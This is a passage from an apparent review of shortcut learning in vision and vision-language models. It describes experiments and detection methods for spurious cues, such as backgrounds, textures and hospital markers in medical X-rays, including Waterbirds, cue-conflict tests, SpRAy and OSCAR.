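Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose two mechanisms for mirages. A model may answer directly from the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two models and could often predict which of the answers given with the image present were mirages. However, they counted an answer as a mirage if the model gave nearly the same response without the image. That definition includes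 answers that a model reached by reading an X-ray correctly but could also have guessed. They leave causal tests of the two mechanisms to future work.

### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues' remedy, B-Clean, runs every model under comparison without images and deletes each question that at least one of them gets right. It then compares the models on the remaining questions with images. Applied to three benchmarks and three models, it deleted 74 to 77% of the questions and changed the ranking of the models on two of the benchmarks.

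Luck accounts for some of these deletions. If three models guess independently on five-option questions, at least one is right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. A benchmark with no hints would therefore lose about half its questions.

The questions left after the clean-up are also a biased sample, because GPT-5.1 got every one of them wrong without the image. Whenever it gives the same answer with the image, it is wrong again. On MicroVQA, its accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the clean-up, below the 20% expected from guessing. This could mean that GPT-5.1 often kept its text-based answers, or that the remaining questions are unusually hard or have faulty answer keys. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new accuracies as absolute measures.

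While building a benchmark on Polish culture, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026, *Jako Tako or Fluent?*) rewrote or removed questions that models could answer from text alone. They also gave models the image and the answer options without the question, and revised the items that models still got right too often.

### Changing the evidence while the image is present

Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, asked 20 models each of 2,579 Japanese medical licensing questions with and without its images. They sorted the results into questions that a model got right both times, only with the images, only without them, or never. Removing the images lowered commercial models' scores by 5.7 points on questions for physicians and 39.8 points on questions for public health nurses. This sorting can't show whether a model used the image, the text or both when it answered a question with images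 that it also got right without them.

To test whether models rely on the image, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept each question but replaced the chest X-ray with another patient's. In one condition, both patients had the finding in question or both lacked it. In the other, only one of them had it. A model that uses the evidence should keep its answer in the first condition and change it in the second.

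One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question. Three other vision-language models kept 74 to 78% of their correct answers when shown an image from a different patient with the same label, and changed 48 to 54% of them when the new patient had the opposite label. These models clearly used the image, but they kept about half of the answers that should have changed.

Some models probably kept their answers because they misread the new X-ray, rather than because they relied on the question text. A classifier that received the X-ray without the question also kept about 40% of its correct answers after the label changed.

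The same study shows that an image-free score can be a poor predictor of this behaviour. Without an X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding and so scored zero on them, but it kept 46% of its correct answers after an opposite-label swap. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 52% after such a swap and 64% with no X-ray.

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) removed only the lesion, whereas swapping patients changes everything in the image. A program painted over the lesion with plausible tissue. As a control, the same program repainted a region of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. They measured how often a model denied the finding or referred the case, then subtracted the rate on control images from the rate on erased images. This gap is zero for a model that always gives the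 same answer and for one that reacts only to traces of editing.

| Model | Correct on images with lesions | Reports finding after erasure | Reports finding on lesion-free images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
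| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

The first four rows are among the nine commercial models in the study. All nine were about equally accurate on images with lesions, but they differed by 20 points in how often they reported a lesion that had been removed. When given a plain grey image, none reported a finding and all asked for a better image, as the instructions allowed, so all nine would have passed a test that used only blank images.

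Two specialists checked 36 of the erasures and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they accepted, the commercial models reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 56.1%). On the other 16, they reported it 64.6% of the time. Visible traces of the finding therefore explain part of the effect, but apparently not all of it. The models may also have responded to the surrounding tissue or to instruments in the picture, and the experiment doesn't separate these influences.

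Gurram and colleagues trained MedScope-4B, a small open model, on images edited in this way, and it did far better than the commercial models on the edited test images. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from the same video, with a polyp in one frame but not the other. The gap on these pairs was only 0.243, the same as before training. After they added unedited images to the training data, a new version reached a gap of 0.612 on similar pairs from a hospital that had supplied none of the added images.

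## Experiments that plant, move or reverse a spurious cue

These experiments keep the object and change only a cue that should not matter, such as the water behind a bird. Erasing a lesion from a scan does the reverse, removing the right evidence and keeping everything else. Changing only the misleading cue measures reliance on it more directly than other designs do, because the rest of the picture stays the same and the model can still use the object instead.

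The natural measure of an edit's effect is the share of images on which the model's answer changes. Most studies report accuracy before and after the edit, which can understate the effect. If a new background turns 12 right answers out of 100 into wrong ones and 5 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy falls by 7 points, although at least 17 answers have changed.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

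Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a standard test of this kind, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took bird photographs that come with an exact outline of each bird, labelled each species as a waterbird (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) or a landbird, and pasted each cut-out bird onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake or a forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

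Label and background define four groups, and a model's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any of them. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set. A rule that uses only the background therefore has an average accuracy of 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

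Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in the ordinary way, which minimises the average loss, and with a method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group instead:

min_θ max_g E[l(θ; x, y) | g],

where θ stands for the network's weights and g for the group. It requires a background label for every training image.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
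|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, until the training data fit perfectly | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, one pass | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, until the training data fit perfectly | 97.4% | 76.9% |

The average accuracy of 97.3% is barely two points above that of the background rule. After one pass through the data, the ordinary network was nearly equivalent to that rule. With longer training it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, but it misclassified 40% of new images in its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the problem was generalisation, because the network could fit the exceptions without learning a rule that worked for similar birds.

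Worst-group accuracy can reflect class imbalance as well as reliance on the background. Fewer than a quarter of the training birds are waterbirds, so a network may favour "landbird" on any background. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water separates the two effects, and showing the network the same bird on both backgrounds separates them better.

The measure also works on unedited photographs if someone has labelled the cue. On celebrity faces, an ordinary network distinguished blond from dark hair with 94.8% average accuracy but only 41.1% in the worst group. The smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. The groups in these photographs may differ in more than the labelled cue, so the evidence about that cue is weaker than in Waterbirds.

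### Changing the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs

Waterbirds has an artificially strong correlation between bird type and background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks rely on the backgrounds in ImageNet's own photographs. They sorted photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, and separated each object from its background. To make background-only images, they covered the object with copies of a strip from the same background. They also pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random one.

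The results below are for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other on just the nine classes. Random guessing would give 11.1% accuracy.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

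The two networks are equally accurate on the original photographs, but the second relies more on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues measure this reliance as the gap between the last two rows, which is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. They could not explain why ImageNet training helps. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and more training images made no noticeable difference.

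The same-class condition is an important control because moving an object to another background of its own class lowered the ImageNet-trained network's accuracy by 13.9 points, even though the new background still matched the correct class. Much of that loss presumably comes from rough cutting and pasting. Someone who compared only the original photographs with the random backgrounds would have attributed the whole 19.9-point drop to the misleading background. That is more than three times the 6.0-point gap between the same-class and random backgrounds.

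Xiao and colleagues report that one network needed the background to classify 35% of images correctly. They counted every image that the network got right in its original form but wrong with a random background. The figure therefore includes errors caused by pasting the object onto a new background, and the true share is probably lower.

They also searched for the most damaging background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one of the many backgrounds tried made the network predict the background's class, so this figure describes a worst case. The most effective insect backgrounds misled the network on up to 52% of objects that were not insects.

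More accurate networks tended to score higher on background-only images but lose less accuracy when the background was misleading. A network can therefore become better at extracting information from backgrounds while relying on it less when the object is visible. Training on random backgrounds reduced this reliance, raising accuracy on objects with random backgrounds by 17.3 points and lowering background-only accuracy to about 15%, though accuracy on the original photographs also fell somewhat.

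### Texture against shape

A cue-conflict test combines evidence for two classes in one image and records which class the model chooses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these from 16 everyday categories, using only source pictures that all four of their convolutional networks had classified correctly. People and networks then classified the same images.

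The result is a shape bias,

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ),

where nₛ counts the answers that match the shape and nₜ those that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2 to 42.9% for the other three networks.

Geirhos and colleagues also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture doesn't force a preference for texture. This network was more accurate than the standard one under almost every distortion they tried, but less accurate on clean photographs. A network trained on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones reached 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

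Elephant skin, for example, is part of the elephant, so texture and shape are both core features in most of these images. The experiment measures how much a network relies on one relative to the other, and a preference for texture is therefore a different fault from a preference for water.

### Removing one cue instead of forcing a choice

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the conflict-image experiment favoured texture for networks and shape for people. Style transfer applied the texture to the background as well as the object, so the texture covered a larger area. People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

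They weakened one property at a time instead. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the results. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks each kept.

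| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about four fifths of its accuracy without fine texture, but only slightly more than a quarter when shuffling broke up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training considerably reduces this reliance.

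Both results could hold for the same network, because forcing a choice between cues tests which one has more weight, while removing a cue tests whether the others are enough. For example, a network might add up points for each class and pick the highest total. Texture gives its class 3 points, shape gives its class 2, and no other class ever gets more than 1. The network answers "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin, and it follows texture on every such image, so its shape bias is zero. On an ordinary cat, it still answers "cat" without the texture (2 points against 1) or without the shape (3 against 1).

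The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose shape gives the correct class 3 points and texture gives it 2, but a cluttered background sometimes gives another class 4 points. The network classifies a normal cluttered photograph correctly, 5 points to 4, but fails, 3 to 4, when the texture is removed. A conflict test would still show a perfect shape bias. Shape beats texture 3 to 2 when there is no clutter, and when there is, the network's answer matches neither cue and is excluded from the calculation.

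Burgert and colleagues' conclusion about texture is less certain than their title suggests, because they suppressed texture less strongly than shape. In their own check of the method, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the measured texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the measured shape. Shuffling also creates a grid of artificial edges, and part of ResNet-50's collapse may be a reaction to that grid. The model is known to react badly to such patterns, and has labelled pictures with black patches "crossword puzzle". Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the edits don't fully suppress the features they target and can introduce artefacts.

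How much a model relies on each cue also depends on the task. When ResNet-50 was trained on other kinds of image, removing colour hurt performance more than suppressing other cues on most of the medical datasets. Smoothing texture hurt performance far more on aerial and satellite images than on everyday photographs. Fields and residential areas are partly defined by their texture, so relying on it may be appropriate.

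The shape bias score also doesn't distinguish a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures from one that recognises 80% and 20%, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. When they let convolutional networks choose from all of ImageNet's labels rather than a preselected few, the answer matched the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, so the score leaves out about three quarters of the answers. People also disagreed about which texture they saw in the images, with agreement of only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

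Kim and colleagues made new images that show one cue at a time, in classes that people can recognise by that cue, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture. They measured a network's sensitivity to a cue as the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label in the network's full list of answers. ResNet-50's bias towards texture was 0.49, almost balanced, compared with 0.77 on the older images. But this compares how well a network recognises clocks by shape with how well it recognises strawberries by texture, so it can't show which cue the network would use if both were in the same picture.

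### Varying a cue's reliability during training

The experiments so far mostly test finished networks. Planting a cue in the training data also allows researchers to control how reliable it is. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, gave each of CIFAR-10's ten classes its own texture pattern and overlaid a faint pattern on every photograph. They varied the probability p that the pattern matched the photograph's class. With K classes, the pattern carries

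I(Y; T) = log₂K + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

bits of information about the label. For ten classes, this is zero at p = 0.10, 1.72 bits at p = 0.75 and 3.32 bits at p = 1.

Researchers tested the networks on conflict images, which paired an object from one class with the pattern from another. In one experiment, they trained only a new final classifier on fixed features, most of them from pre-trained networks. In another, they trained two whole convolutional networks.

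| Match probability p | Final classifier: right on conflict images | Final classifier: chose the pattern | Whole network: right on conflict images | Whole network: chose the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.50 | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 0.75 | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 1.00 | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

At p = 0.75, a quarter of the training images contradicted the pattern, but the networks trained end to end still classified three quarters of the conflict images by the pattern. The final classifiers were much less affected, perhaps because most of them could use object features that a pre-trained network had learned. Transformers can also be misled, as in a simpler task with artificial shapes, where a small transformer correctly classified every image whose texture and shape matched as in training, but only 3.8% of those where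 they conflicted.

Blurring or otherwise degrading the training images did not prevent the shortcut as long as the pattern still predicted the class. In one comparison, ordinary accuracy revealed little about the shortcut. Two classifiers on the same vision transformer were right on 89.4% and 89.1% of images with the usual match between pattern and class. On conflict images, the first, trained at p = 0.50, was right 72.5% of the time, while the second, trained on degraded images with p = 1, was right 3.7% of the time.

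The evidence that a cue's reliability matters is stronger than the evidence that it matters early in training. The experiments on final classifiers did not vary the timing. Park and colleagues first trained whole networks at p = 0.10, then continued training on images with a highly predictive pattern. The networks chose the pattern on 82.7% of conflict images after one pass and on all of them after 48. The most recent training data seem to have mattered more than the first, so fine-tuning a carefully trained network on a small local archive could make it rely on a spurious cue if the archive contains one.

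### CLIP and multimodal models

Models trained on huge collections of web images have no single planted correlation to reverse, so researchers compare their results on different sets of natural photographs. CounterAnimal, one of the datasets used in *SwordBench* (2026), contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist. One part shows the animals in their usual surroundings and the other shows them in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. The dataset was designed to reveal weaknesses in CLIP models that ImageNet had not revealed.

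*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model in the original study is more than five points less accurate on the unusual photographs. It also tests a method that masks out the background before classification. Masking should have closed the gap if the background caused it, but for some models the gap hardly changed, staying at around 10 points for one large model and 6 for another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the lost accuracy to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. For example, a polar bear on grass may be further from the camera or facing away. Natural photographs avoid the artefacts of pasting, but they can differ in more than the background.

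CLIP models seem less prone to visual shortcuts than classifiers trained on a fixed set of labels. *From What to How* (2025) found them better than linear classifiers at distinguishing true members of a class from images that contain only a spurious cue. CLIP models were much worse when a class name was ambiguous, like "crane" for a bird or a machine, or when the image contained misleading text.

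For models that answer questions in words, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated the search for cues. GPT-4 lists things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs of hydrants by how clearly they show a road. The model under test has to say whether there is a hydrant in the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs, and the measure is

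gap = P("yes" | object, cue) − P("yes" | object, no cue).

The same calculation on photographs without the object shows whether the cue makes the model report things that aren't there.

Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported nonexistent hydrants seven times as often in street scenes as in random images. On a set of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini's recognition rate was 88.0% when the most influential cue for each object was present and 67.6% when it was absent. It reported nonexistent objects 26 times as often when the cue was present. Prompts that warned the models about the cue made little difference.

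These are small or older models, and the method probably exaggerates the average effect of a cue because it measures many candidate cues per object and keeps the one with the largest gap, which may be partly due to chance. Hosseini and colleagues did find, though, that the gaps exceeded a random baseline. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be harder to see for reasons unrelated to the missing road.

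### Cues that nobody suspects

Sagawa and colleagues could reverse the water background because they had planted it themselves. An engineer who receives a finished network has to guess which cue to change, and a network that passes tests for hospital tags may still rely on a cue nobody thought of. SpurLens widens the search, but only to cues that a language model can name and an object detector can find. Its filters discard candidates such as sunlight, and it would probably not propose the faint noise pattern of one hospital's scanner.

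Pasted birds and repainted cats also look unnatural, so tests that use them need a control like Xiao and colleagues' same-class backgrounds.

### When the cue and the label never separate

Worst-group accuracy depends on images in which the cue and the label disagree, and these may be scarce. Sagawa and colleagues balanced their validation set, which researchers use to choose between models and settings. If it had been as skewed as the training data, it would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land, and one image would have changed the accuracy on that group by seven points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts when such images were scarce, and found that the scarcity made the choice of models and settings unreliable.

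When the correlation is perfect, so that every waterbird in the data is on water and every landbird is on land, two of the four groups are empty: waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Without those images, accuracy can't distinguish a rule based on the bird from one based on the water. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* still counts the water as spurious, because the strength of a correlation doesn't affect whether the feature is relevant to the task.

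Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a version of Waterbirds like this, with 2,066 training birds. They started from DINOv2, a pre-trained vision transformer, and showed every test bird on both land and water backgrounds. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Classifying by background alone would have scored zero, so the network made some use of the bird, although the training labels did not favour the bird over the background.

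They then added a penalty for relying on the background. They took 64 birds, showed each on both land and water, and averaged the difference this made to the network's internal numbers. This gives a direction v that represents the background. In its simplest form, the penalty is

E[(∇s(z) · v)²],

where z is the network's internal list of numbers for an image and s is the class score. The penalty is large if moving z along v changes the score. During training, the network could shift the background information to a different direction that the penalty no longer covered, so Fel and colleagues recalculated v every 100 steps. Several versions of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%. What separated the bird from the water was the 64 pairs, which needed no class labels but did need someone to suspect the background and edit the pictures.

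A second experiment concerned collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest drain that is visible on X-rays. In the training set, 576 patients had both the condition and a drain, and 576 had neither. An ordinary classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. Fel and colleagues had a language model inspect features inside the network and pick out those that looked spurious, rather than naming the drain themselves. Some classifiers with penalties based on these features matched or exceeded the one trained on balanced data.

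Nobody has to suspect the drain for this to work, but it still requires counterexamples. Fel and colleagues turned the chosen features into directions using 600 further X-rays in which drains were equally common with and without a collapsed lung. The knee archive contains no counterexamples, so someone would have to make them.

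## Spurious cues found in real datasets and clinical models

Experiments with planted cues show that networks can learn spurious cues, but not whether models trained on ordinary data have learned any. Some of the best-documented real cases are in medical imaging, where hospitals differ in their equipment, patients and ways of taking images. Nobody had planted these cues, so researchers had to find them by working back from a suspicious result.

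### Pneumonia, hip fractures and COVID-19

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

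At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Mount Sinai supplied more than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases but only about a fifth of the other images, so a rule that used only the hospital would reach an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays, and its attribution maps highlighted, among other things, the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the picture.

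The lower score on the outside test set in Indiana raised the suspicion, but it could also have come from differences between the patients, so Zech and colleagues varied the training data. When pneumonia rates were equal at the two sites, a network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out images. When the rates differed tenfold, the held-out score rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue, but it doesn't establish that they used the tokens, because those maps came from the network that identified the hospital.

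Tests on matched data revealed a similar fault in hip-fracture models. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) combined 17,587 radiographs with five facts about the patient, such as age, and 14 about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner used and whether the order was urgent. Their models could predict all 19 facts from the image to some extent, and they predicted the model of scanner almost perfectly.

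The hip fracture model had an AUC of 0.78 on a random test set. When Badgeley and colleagues balanced the test set so that patient traits no longer predicted a fracture, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they balanced the hospital variables too, it fell to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), about the same as guessing. The balanced set still contained broken hips, so a model that recognised fractures should have kept much of its accuracy. However, balancing may leave harder cases, and it doesn't identify which of the 19 variables the model used. If the model's score partly reflects the patient's age, a doctor who considers both the score and the patient's age will count age twice.

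In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using an outside test set, attribution maps and edited images. They explain that developers had often taken positive and negative X-rays from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. The networks' AUC fell from about 0.99 on held-out images to below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. The maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

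DeGrave and colleagues then produced the strongest of the three pieces of evidence by swapping these markers between positive and negative X-rays, which shifted the networks' scores.

### Grouping attribution maps by similarity

DeGrave and colleagues recognised a marker by looking at maps. But as Delzer and Bender point out, a network may rely on a cue that appears in only some images, so someone who inspects a few maps may see only sensible ones. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole dataset, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*.

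A program computes an attribution map for every image of a class, usually by layer-wise relevance propagation, and may shrink the maps to speed up the comparison. It then scores the similarity of each pair of maps hᵢ and hⱼ, for example as

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Each map keeps its links to its nearest neighbours only, and the other scores become zero. The links form a matrix S, from which the program computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and the diagonal matrix D holds the sum of each row of S. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give every map a short list of coordinates, and maps with strong links end up close together. An ordinary clustering program, or a person looking at a plot, can then pick out the groups. Finally, someone looks at images from each group and decides whether the model had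 a good reason for its answer.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this method to a horse classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of web photographs. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that is not a deep neural network. One group of maps showed horses and riders, another showed the hurdles of riding competitions, and others were bright at a photographer's tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the model classified the picture as a horse. A 2026 experiment has since cast doubt on the finding about the tag.

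The tag suited the method because it was always small and in much the same place, so the maps that highlighted it looked alike. A cue that moves around or fills the picture produces less similar pixel maps. For such cues, the program can compute the maps at a deeper layer of the network, where a colour and the object that has it may occupy different channels. Delzer and Bender found that the choice of layer affected the results more than any other setting, and they had to find the best layer by trial and error.

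### Asking people to label internal features

Singla and Feizi used the units in a network's last hidden layer to find the core and spurious regions in ImageNet images. Unlike an attribution map, which covers a single image, these units respond to patterns that recur across many images. They started with a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, which means it was trained on images with small changes chosen to fool it. The units of such networks tend to match patterns that people can recognise.

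For each class, they estimated a unit's contribution to the class score by multiplying its average activation by its weight in the final layer, and kept the top five units. For each unit, five online workers viewed the images that activated it most, along with heatmaps and versions that exaggerated the pattern it responded to, and decided whether that pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A unit counted as spurious if most workers chose a separate object or the background. Of the 1,160 units, 160 were spurious, spread over 93 of the 232 classes. All five units were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

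The labels so far describe patterns that one unusual network responds to. To test ordinary networks, Singla and Feizi took, for each unit, the 65 training images from the class that activated it most, and added noise where the unit's heatmap was bright. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious region reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 20 percentage points more than noise on at least one core region. This count exaggerates how often spurious regions matter more overall, because it compares the spurious region where noise reduced accuracy most with the core region where it reduced accuracy least. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on core regions as from noise on spurious ones.

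Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the labelling to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 630 spurious class-unit pairs in 357 of them. Whether a unit is core or spurious depends on the class. For example, a unit that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

They then dispensed with the noise and ranked the existing photographs. An image's spuriosity for class c is

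(1 / |S(c)|) Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where the sum runs over the class's spurious units S(c), rᵢ(x) is a unit's activation on image x, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Otters in rippling water score high and otters on land score low. The difference in a model's accuracy between high- and low-ranked images is its spurious gap.

All 89 models that Wang and colleagues tested were less accurate on low-ranked images. CLIP models had the largest gaps and adversarially trained ones the smallest. The gaps for individual classes were highly correlated across models, so Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's biases depend far more on its training data than on the training method. But this pattern would also arise if the low-ranked images were harder. Wang and colleagues also found some classes where accuracy was lower with the cue present. In these classes, the cue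 was often more strongly associated with a different label, and many of the high-ranked images had wrong labels or showed several objects.

For a new dataset, the method keeps the units of the ImageNet network and trains only a final layer, which takes minutes. On Waterbirds, it found units that responded to the background. On celebrity photographs used to study hair colour and gender, it found units that responded to faces, and the images that activated them most and least suggested that a classifier might link brown skin with brown hair. On a set of face photographs not designed to contain spurious cues, it found the colour pink as a cue for "female" and a suit and tie as a cue for "male".

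### Comparing the maps of three models

Some cues mean nothing to a person looking at a map. For example, a network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but doctors generally can't say how. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical comparison called OSCAR for such cases. It needs three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on data where the suspected attribute is balanced, and one trained to predict the attribute itself.

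A program divides every test image into regions, such as the squares of a grid or the parts of a brain atlas. For each network, it ranks the regions of each image by their average attribution and takes each region's median rank across all images. If the network under test uses the patient's sex, its ranking should resemble that of the network trained to predict sex.

Two rankings can also be similar for an innocent reason, such as the most informative parts of a face being near the middle of the picture. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation. It fits a straight line that predicts the tested network's ranks from the balanced network's ranks and keeps the errors, e_T. It does the same for the attribute network, giving e_A, and reports

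ρ = corr(e_T, e_A).

To judge whether ρ could be due to chance, the program shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled rankings correlate as strongly. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks, and shuffling destroys this pattern, so the test probably makes chance agreement look rarer than it is.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on networks with a known fault. They built training sets in which 99.5% of the images linked blond hair with women, or fluid around the lungs with female patients. The partial correlations for these two tasks were between 0.76 and 0.97, depending on the network and the regions. For Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans, the correlation was 0.89. As they added images that broke the link, worst-group accuracy rose and the correlation fell.

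They also tested whether a simple classifier could recover the attribute from a network's last hidden layer. For hair colour, it recovered the person's gender with an AUC of 0.982 from the most biased network and 0.972 from the balanced one, although the two networks differed greatly in worst-group accuracy. OSCAR separated them much better.

To use the method, someone has to suspect the attribute and have labels for it, the images have to be aligned so that a given region shows the same thing in each, and there must be enough data to train a balanced network. Even then, the result is a correlation between attribution maps. Achara and colleagues also weakened the implicated regions at test time, which improved worst-group accuracy and gives some evidence that those regions mattered.

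### Searching with only the model's output

OSCAR and SpRAy need attribution maps, and the most common methods for computing them need access to the network's internals. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an auditor can only submit images and read the output probabilities.

Their program starts with a prompt such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator produces an image from the prompt, and the classifier estimates the probability that the image belongs to the class under study. One language model suggests changes to the prompt based on whether the probability is rising and how low it still is, and another rewrites the prompt. The program splits successful prompts into single words, generates an image for each word, and keeps the five words whose images receive the highest probabilities. A search for one class runs for up to 1,000 rounds of about 15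 seconds each, or up to roughly four hours on two high-end graphics processors.

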